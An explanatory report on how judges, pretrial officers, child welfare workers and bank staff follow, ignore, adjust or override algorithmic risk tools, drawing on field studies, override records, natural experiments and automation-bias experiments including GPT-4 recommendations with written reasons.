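Judges may also follow a tool they have doubts about. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores. Some of these judges may have reached those decisions for their own reasons.

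Managers can also encourage staff to use a tool by organising the work around it. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and colleagues spent two years studying an American child welfare system, including observing 80 team meetings and interviewing 20 people. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), an overview of this research, describes one algorithm that caseworkers found more useful than others. It became essential to decisions, but only after the agency's leaders invested heavily in changing how staff made them. Caseworkers may therefore follow a tool because it helps them, even when they have time to do otherwise.

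### Ignoring the tool

Pennsylvania's courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. Its developers wanted to help judges identify people who could receive an alternative to the usual sentence. The tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. Judges don't see the total, which ranges from 0 to 18. If it is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation to find out more about the defendant, usually by ordering a background report. If the total is in the middle, the form shows "NA".

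Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state commission that developed the tool. Only two judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission's data showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports, so the finding doesn't depend only on what judges said.

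The Pennsylvania tool advised judges on whether to order a report, but they already had settled practices. Some ordered one in every trial case, others almost never did, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. Following advice to order a report could also harm defendants, because a report could take 60 days or more. One judge refused to leave someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Staff can accept a pre-filled benefit refusal with a click but have to do more work to disagree, whereas these judges could ignore the tool with no effort and faced a delay of weeks if they followed it.

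The commission had also made the tool less informative. An earlier version showed judges the person's score and how it compared with other people's. In response to more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, the commission replaced this with a label that is the same for the people least likely to reoffend and those most likely to. The change reduced the risk of judges using a high score to justify a harsher sentence, but it also gave them less reason to look at the form.

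Staff elsewhere ignored tools because they distrusted them or resented being watched. Christin studied five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and then four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores, and some questioned the reliability of tools made by for-profit companies, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Some journalists also avoided the software that counted their readers, although managers had put it on every employee's computer.

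Brayne did five years of fieldwork on the Los Angeles police, according to Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas publication. On one patrol, an officer had a printout of places where software predicted crime, because the laptops in police cars struggled to load even a web browser. He also typed in his location instead of letting the car's tracker record it. He said the police union opposed tracking, The Intercept (2021) reports.

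In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Christin compare a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. They conclude that staff in both resented predictive software because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Staff resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. This explanation fits the officer who typed in his location, but not most of the Pennsylvania judges. Managers weren't using the sentencing tool to monitor the judges, many of whom wanted more data. Even judges who strongly supported other risk tools found this one unhelpful.

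### Adjusting the inputs

A judge who gets a risk score may not know how much judgment went into it. In Virginia, pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, score their answers and prepare a report for the court. Software converts the total score into a risk level, then uses that level and the type of charge to recommend release or detention. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 26 people across 11 states and another 48 in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend hearings.

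Riley found that officers interpreted the same questions differently. One counted defendants as employed if they worked at least 20 hours a week. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and didn't count odd jobs. Suppose the tool recommends detention at six points, and a man with five points would get a sixth for being unemployed. If he works 25 hours a week at a regular job, the tool will recommend release if the first officer scores him and detention if the second does, yet both officers will appear to have followed the tool.

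Officers sometimes changed answers deliberately. One said that when a defendant was close to the threshold, they would go back to the questions on employment and drug use and "play with it" to see whether the recommendation changed to release. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer let the defendant have the better result if the new answers seemed legitimate.

A limit on formal overrides gives officers another reason to work around the tool. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations, so an officer with 200 cases can override 30. An officer who disagrees with 50 recommendations can deal with the other 20 by adding a written explanation for the court or by interpreting an answer differently. Recorded overrides would then be 15% of cases, although the officer disagreed with 25%. The limit did not constrain some officers. One thought that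 nobody should override the tool, while another overrode it so often that the state questioned him but never punished him.

Jail staff who never use the software could still affect whether a defendant is released. Virginia's tool requires an interview, and pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that guards falsely reported that defendants had refused interviews to avoid arranging them. A defendant who isn't interviewed has no score, which a judge may take as a sign that the defendant wouldn't cooperate.

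Kentucky limits this variation by calculating scores in state-run call centres, with a tool that doesn't require an interview. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, which they can use to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. This supports Brayne and Christin's argument that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than eliminating it. A defendant's lawyer can challenge a judge's reasoning in open court, but may never learn how an officer in a jail defined employment.

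### Citing the score for a decision already made

Many of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When judges departed from a score, they often said they were doing so "despite" the score and gave a brief reason. One judge admitted to sometimes citing the score and the law to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up.

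It's hard to tell from such a case whether the score affected the outcome. The judge may already have favoured release, but he might not have risked it without a score he could partly blame if it went wrong. If so, the tool influenced the decision by making it easier to defend, even if it didn't change his view of the defendant.

Judges worried much more about wrongly releasing someone than about wrongly detaining someone. If a released defendant hurt someone, the case could be in the newspaper the next day, and judges in two of the courts had to stand for re-election. Esthappan found no comparable public scrutiny of judges who detained people with low scores. A judge could therefore point to a low score to defend a release, but could also ignore the score and detain the person with little risk of public criticism.

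Pretrial officers had similar fears. Some overrode the tool's recommendations to release people accused of rape or child sexual abuse because of how release would look, or because they expected blame if the person committed another crime. One officer told Riley that in a rape case they would recommend against bond and "let the judge override me". But if the judge also fears blame, each may leave it to the other to take the risk, and the defendant stays in jail even though the tool recommended release.

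These officers overrode the tool because they feared what would happen if they followed it, which is an exception to the idea that fear of blame makes officials follow a tool. After prosecutors made officers feel personally responsible for recommendations to release people, one agency printed a disclaimer on its reports stating that the software generated the recommendations automatically and that they did not represent the staff's opinions.

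### Asking for an exception

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, describe how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Software calculates whether an applicant is likely to repay and shows a green, yellow or red light. Front-desk staff should generally approve a green application and reject a red one. For a yellow one, they should contact a risk analyst, who can look at other evidence and decide largely independently of the software.

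This safeguard helps when the software can't reach a clear recommendation, but not when it gives a clear recommendation that is wrong. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system couldn't represent this and treated him as having no income. Someone had to notice the error and overrule the software.

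Staff can also bypass the software. One banker doubted that the bank could give a home loan to parents on parental leave, but a colleague thought the case made sense and suggested processing it manually. Exceptions like this depend on staff who meet the applicant, understand why the form doesn't fit, and have permission to use another procedure. When people apply online, there may be nobody to notice that their circumstances are unusual.

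Personal discretion can also hurt applicants. An adviser complained that credit staff sometimes rejected a sound business because another company in the same industry had once defaulted. A researcher described banks that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad feeling about it, even when the paperwork looked good. An applicant would find it hard to challenge either reason.

In American courts, staff sometimes negotiate exceptions informally. One head of pretrial services, who had no formal override policy to use, built good relations with the judges, attended their meetings and brought them cake. She also arranged for her supervisors to add written accounts of defendants to the papers judges received. The person who described this to Riley said the accounts had no basis in science or best practice. They gave the supervisors more influence, but that influence depended on a personal relationship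 that defendants knew nothing about.

### Advice that binds and rules that don't

Automation creep does not always turn advice into a binding rule, and in these studies stronger rules did not always leave staff with less discretion. Virginia's cap on overrides formally restricted officers, but they found ways around it. Pennsylvania's legislature required a sentencing tool and the state's criminal courts received instructions to consult it, but almost none of the judges Pruss interviewed did. In the courts Esthappan studied, judges were free to ignore the score, but some relied on it when they had no time to read the file.

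Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, objects that studies of judges' responses to risk scores often focus on individual traits and attitudes, and overlook the laws and procedures that affect how judges can act on a score. But the effect of a formal rule also depends on the rest of the job. Officers may be able to get around a cap on overrides by reinterpreting the inputs, and judges who are allowed to disagree with a score may not have time to do so.

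The table summarises when each response appeared and how an override log would probably record it.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Following the output | Little time or other information, or work organised around the tool | Agreement |
| Ignoring the tool | Unhelpful output, no monitoring, and extra work or delay if staff act on it | Agreement whenever the two happen to match |
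| Adjusting the inputs | Vague definitions and limits on overrides | Agreement |
| Justifying a decision | Fear of public blame | Agreement when the output suits, an override when it doesn't |
| Asking for an exception | Contact with the person affected and authority to use another procedure | An override, or no output at all |

A judge who ignores the tool could therefore have similar logs to one who relies on it entirely. The tool may also constrain staff in only one direction. Suppose it recommends release for 100 people and detention for another 100, and staff override 30 of the release recommendations but only 2 of the detention recommendations. The tool then determines the outcome for 98% of the people it recommends detaining, even though the overall override rate of 16% might suggest that staff use their own judgment.

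Real courts are unlikely to be so one-sided. One judge in Esthappan's study routinely disregarded high scores that she thought were exaggerated, such as the score of a 62-year-old with a long record who was caught with 0.1 grams of crack. Still, an agency that wants to detect creep should look separately at decisions that help people and decisions that harm them.

### How far to trust the accounts

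Interviews are weak evidence of how independent someone is, because people tend to think well of their own judgment. Nine of the Pennsylvania judges told Pruss that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. In the German lending study, a risk manager insisted that people make the decisions, yet some bank staff misunderstood the software they relied on, calling it AI when it followed fixed rules.

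Admissions that make the speaker look worse deserve more weight. A judge has little reason to falsely claim not to have had time to read a file, and an officer has little reason to pretend to have changed answers. Observation can also support what people say. One judge had told Esthappan that the scores overlooked dangerous weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing a low score and order the defendant detained because of a high-capacity gun magazine.

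How researchers gain access may also affect what they find. Esthappan needed approval from court administrators, who helped with recruitment, and interviewed 44% of the judges handling these hearings in the four courts. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 17% of them. Those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, which makes their lack of interest in this tool more striking. In the first part of her research, Riley mainly approached places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, where officials may have thought harder than those elsewhere about how to use risk scores.

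Access was even harder to get in banking. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024) explains that lenders guard their procedures from competitors and from people who might exploit them, so the Berlin institute's lending study relied on people who were willing to talk. Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, only ten of whom worked for lenders, and held a discussion with 13 people, but did not observe anyone deciding on a loan. Their study is better evidence of how banks intend exceptions to work than of how often staff make them.

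None of these studies took place in a benefit office, which matters most for the finding that staff ignore tools. A judge has high status and can disregard a label on a form without asking anyone. A benefit official whose screen already shows a refusal has to deal with it before closing the case, and may need a supervisor's permission to change it. Benefit officials may follow tools more often than judges do, or put more effort into adjusting what they enter.

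## Override records and natural experiments

An agency can cite its override rate to show that its staff are in charge, but the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and staff override 30. If all 30 overrides fix errors, 20 errors remain. If all 30 replace correct outputs with wrong ones, 80 errors remain. The override rate is 3% in both cases, but staff catch 60% of the tool's errors in the first and none in the second.

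In general, if W outputs are wrong, staff override V, and C of those overrides correct an error, then

errors remaining = W + V − 2C.

In yes-or-no decisions, where reversing a wrong output always gives the right one, overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half the overrides are right.

An override log records only how often staff override the tool. To find out how often the tool is wrong and how often staff correct it, an agency needs the correct answer for a sample of cases, including ones that staff left alone. It could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample afresh without seeing the tool's output. Even without such a sample, the agency knows that staff can't have corrected more errors than the number of overrides in the log. If 5% of outputs are wrong and staff override 0.6% of all outputs, they catch at most 12% of the errors.

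### Override rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

Polish job centre advisers could override the algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, but Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, describes the system as acting "almost entirely unilaterally". Advisers interviewed jobseekers at a computer and chose from fixed answers, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work, according to HIIG. The software scored each item from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's category, according to GISWatch, an annual report on digital rights.

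Advisers who left a category unchanged didn't necessarily agree with it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. An adviser could also influence the category by choosing a different answer, as some pretrial officers in Virginia did. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly because Parliament had not specified in law which data the system could use. The tribunal ruled that the system breached data protection standards, and the government withdrew it in 2019.

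Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. At the lowest scores, police check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Officers can raise a score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave the same figure a decade later in a New York Times report, republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). They may have measured it again or repeated the old number. An audit reported in the AI Incident Database found that officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked, which suggests that some of the agreement came from lack of time.

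The Star also reports that VioGén had scored 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings as being at negligible or low risk. These cases don't provide an error rate, because they leave out women with the same scores who were not harmed again. The Interior Ministry, which was still running the system in 2024, says 14% of women with a low score reported being harmed again. If officers had raised the scores of 50 in every 1,000 of these women, they could have identified at most 50 of the 140 who later reported harm, or 36%.

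Even then, it's hard to say which scores were wrong. A low score means harm is unlikely, so some women with accurate low scores will still be attacked. If an officer raises a score and the extra protection prevents an attack, the officer will look mistaken in the records.

Catalonia's RisCanvi tool uses 43 risk factors to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and judges considering parole see its conclusions, according to Euronews (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives no exact override rate, but reports that professionals seem to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases. This may be reasonable, since Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient.

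An override rate also leaves out people who have no score to override. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid RisCanvi risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025). Staff had either never assessed them or let the assessment expire after six months. RisCanvi remains central to parole petitions.

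### Allegheny County's score and its mandatory flag

Much better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which gave researchers its records of scores, staff decisions and what later happened to the children. When someone reports possible neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The law requires an investigation for some serious allegations, such as sexual abuse.

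In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for the remaining reports. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version in use until late 2018. One model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

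If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, meaning that the county should investigate. Supervisors could still decide not to, but had to document their reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors overrode the flag for 21.0% of flagged children, about four times the rate at which Spanish officers changed VioGén's supposedly advisory scores.

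The flag nevertheless changed staff decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because it had no capacity for more. But among reports that met the criteria for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, and the increase lasted throughout the 17 months studied.

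### A fault that produced wrong scores

During those 17 months, a technical fault fed incorrect inputs into the tool, such as a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had seen. The fault allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately, since it could have endangered children.

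| Reports | Share the county investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Reports that had a flag by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports shown a score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, which is their error-catching rate for this kind of error. They also overrode 34% of all flags, so they were only modestly better at rejecting the mistaken ones. (The 34% is higher than Cheng and colleagues' 21%, which counts children over a longer period and uses the recalculated scores.)

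Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. They were about twice as likely to investigate these reports as others with similar displayed scores. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to investigate. Staff investigated reports that should have been flagged about equally often whether the displayed score was high or low.

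Staff could have reached these decisions without noticing the fault, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct records in the county's database. That information would often have led them to the right result whatever the score. Having information from outside the tool is one of the four conditions for a real human decision, and here it protected families from a fault that nobody had yet found.

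De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had also learned to make decisions without the tool, and question whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. This fits the idea that skills decline as people rely on a tool, but it doesn't establish that newer staff are worse at spotting a wrong score.

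### Racial gaps and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, but was 9 under the staff's decisions. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

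| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The gap would have been more than twice as large if staff had followed the scores. But it was almost as small before staff had the tool, so this is weak evidence that they made fairer decisions with the tool than without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap can also reflect real differences in children's needs.

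Correcting the data reversed the comparison of accuracy. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5% in the original data, but the corrected figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result could settle which was more accurate.

Better data wouldn't fully settle whether staff made the right decisions. Researchers counted a decision to investigate as right if the child later went into foster care or somebody soon reported the family again. But an investigation makes foster care more likely, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it. Staff were also trying to decide whether a child needed help now, which isn't quite what the tool predicts.

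### Where the records and interviews agree

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the Allegheny office in July 2021 to watch and interview nine call workers and four supervisors. They report that staff compared the score with details the tool didn't have. In one case the score seemed high because the tool had included the child's father, but the call worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Repeated reports can also raise a score, even if they come from separated parents who keep reporting each other.

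Cheng and colleagues, drawing on the same visits, describe a child with the maximum score of 20. The call worker wanted to drop the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. These accounts fit the records made during the fault, when staff often reached a sensible decision despite a wrong score.

The interviews and records agree less on how much the tool influenced people. Four call workers and a supervisor said they didn't treat its recommendation as a starting point, yet investigations of the highest-scoring families had increased sharply when the tool arrived. The interviews took place years later, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, so both could be right. Staff may also have underestimated its influence on them.

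Most staff knew little about how the tool worked. The county had given them few details because it worried that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Some experimented anyway by leaving a relative out, running the tool, then adding the relative back to see how the score changed. Staff also guessed scores in advance as a kind of game and discussed surprising ones with colleagues at nearby desks.

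### Child protection trials in 2025 and 2026

The Allegheny studies compare different periods or different kinds of report, so something besides the tool could explain part of their results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoids this problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers could see a similar score for some families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children, and each family stayed in the same group after any new report.

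Teams could ignore the score but looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the county investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that a summary of the family's history left them more time to discuss the current allegation and whether the family's circumstances had changed.

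Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the algorithm alone would probably have produced worse results. Their study is a strong counterexample to the idea that people inevitably defer to a score, but it covers only one county, where teams discussed each case and had to agree. The improvement in a combined measure of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied another large county, in the western United States, where an accident of software design meant that the case management system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. If staff and cases were otherwise changing in the same way at both times of day, any new difference between mornings and afternoons was probably due to the score.

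Across about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to scores slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk families, and its influence faded over time. Vaithianathan helped develop tools of this kind, so she had little incentive to understate their effect.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

The influence of risk scores also faded in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider them when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* compared decisions before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release increased only slightly, and over time judges returned to their old habits.

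Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail found that the racial gap in detention grew after the scores were introduced. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Overrides therefore widened the gap in Kentucky, whereas in Allegheny they kept it well below what the tool alone would have produced.

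Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose a tool recommends detention at 14 points or more. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are very similar, so if judges detain 30% of those with 13 points and 45% of those with 14, the recommendation probably explains most of the 15-percentage-point difference. Stevenson and Doleac use this approach, but Grimon and Mills note that it measures the effect only near the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found that in Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges also remained lenient towards young defendants, although the tool rated them as high risk.

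These results count against the idea that people steadily become more dependent on a tool. In Kentucky, Virginia and the western county, staff could depart from a score fairly easily, and its influence declined. In Allegheny, where a supervisor had to document the reasons for rejecting a flag, the effect lasted for at least 17 months. The places differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that how hard it is to disagree with a tool matters more than how long people have used it.

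Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores with a working judge, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In randomly selected cases, a Wisconsin judge saw scores and a release recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool. Seeing them made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Random selection makes the comparison reliable, but one judge can't represent courts in general.

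*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial of the same tool in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. In that study, "release" means only that the judge didn't require cash bail for that arrest. The defendant may stay in jail for another reason, so a change in judges' recorded decisions doesn't necessarily mean more people went home.

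## Experiments on human review of automated advice

Researchers can safely give wrong advice to volunteers in a flight simulator, but not to a child protection team. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and the half who had the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied on the instruments alone.

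Researchers distinguish between errors of commission and omission. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction, like the housing official who reads the dismissal letter and still refuses the claim. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, as when the software doesn't warn that the tax record is a year old and the official never looks at the date.

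In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made commission and omission errors as often as people working alone. Training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It may be easier to teach staff to question a doubtful instruction than to look for problems the software hasn't flagged.

Agencies often rely on a reviewer's sense of duty, but the evidence that this works is mixed. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, those pilots did not do significantly better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias.

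Pilots in the same study were also likely to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there, if they would have expected to see it. An official could therefore honestly but wrongly recall that a file supported the software's refusal.

### Stereotypes and risk scores

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias in public decisions. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of their performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people trust machines too much, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but the 605 participants in the first experiment did not.

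The next experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

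The last experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the officials may also have given the answers they knew would look right.

These results don't contradict the flight experiments, because the comparisons are different. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none, whereas the Dutch experiments compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. Officials who defer too much to any adviser would show no automation bias in the Dutch test, but they could still wrongly refuse claimants by following bad advice.

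Green and Chen tested whether people can tell when a risk score is reliable. They asked online workers to make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial, and varied how they presented the score. Some formats improved the predictions. But in every format, participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. Judges have more experience than online workers but may not get much better feedback, since they never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

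### When people can adjust the advice

People may prefer a tool they can correct, even if their corrections make the results worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 people had to make a prediction. Each chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another, equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it.

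Sele and Chugunova found that participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and that letting them adjust its recommendations raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate, and letting them adjust lowered overall accuracy. For example, suppose one recommendation is off by 2 and another by 20. If someone moves the first a further 6 in the wrong direction and leaves the second alone, the average error rises from 11 to 14.

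An agency might accept some loss of accuracy to get staff to use a good tool. Suppose officials working alone are wrong in 20% of cases and the tool is wrong in 10%. If officials use the tool in 60% of cases, the overall error rate is 14%. If letting officials adjust the tool's output raises use to 67%, the overall error rate stays at or below 14% only if the adjustments raise the tool's error rate to no more than about 11%. If they raise it to 12%, the overall error rate rises to 14.6%.

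Sele and Chugunova point out that this trade-off depends on how reliable the tool is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

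About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI was less accurate (about 85%, compared with about 91–92% for the generic AI), although the researchers did not test either on fresh data.

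The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

The generic AI still affected whom professionals chose. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair AI showed no such tendency. Those using the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

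Advice can change the overall result even if people seem to ignore it. Suppose a man and a woman with equal qualifications apply for each of 1,000 jobs, and managers without AI would choose the man half the time. If an AI always recommends the man and managers follow it 55% of the time, 550 men and 450 women get jobs. The managers have overridden 45% of the recommendations, which looks like independent judgment. A manager who makes 12 of these decisions chooses the man 6.6 times on average, compared with 6 without the AI, so nobody could detect its influence from that manager's record.

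The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but it compared professionals who had AI with professionals who had none, and did not test an AI deciding alone. In the example above, full automation would have given all 1,000 jobs to men, so the managers removed most of the AI's bias by largely ignoring its advice. They would have ignored good advice in the same way, and the professionals in the experiment earned no more with AI than without it.

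The study also gives little support to selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant, but in their analysis those preferences influenced choices just as much when there was no AI.

### Whether written reasons help

Language models can give a reason for each recommendation, which in theory should help reviewers find mistakes. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this with 228 volunteers, 72 of them experts, who screened 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and others saw the recommendation and a written reason for it.

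Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without AI help. Adding a reason made no significant difference when the recommendation rested on factual criteria. But on criteria that called for an opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a reason. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

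A screener can check a factual claim against the application, but it is harder to find evidence against a fluent opinion. Lane and colleagues also point out that the model's stated reason is not a record of how it reached its recommendation, since it produces both by predicting plausible text. An official who reads that a claimant's account "lacks credibility" could also struggle to find evidence against that opinion.

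Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for rejecting an entry were more likely to override the rejection. These screeners may have found mistakes by reading more closely, but they may also have already disagreed and looked harder for reasons to support their view.

In a newer version of the study, recommendations without reasons improved the screeners' decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the written reasons made screeners less likely to reject bad advice, especially when the AI wrongly recommended failing an entry. An earlier version found that both kinds of recommendation improved on unaided screening, so the finding on decision quality is less settled than the one on agreement. A recommendation counted as wrong if an independent expert panel disagreed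 with it, regardless of whether the project later succeeded.

Other recent experiments also find that giving people reasons for an AI's advice affects how often they agree with it more than how accurate their decisions are. In the large behavioural experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written reasons somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the reasons were.

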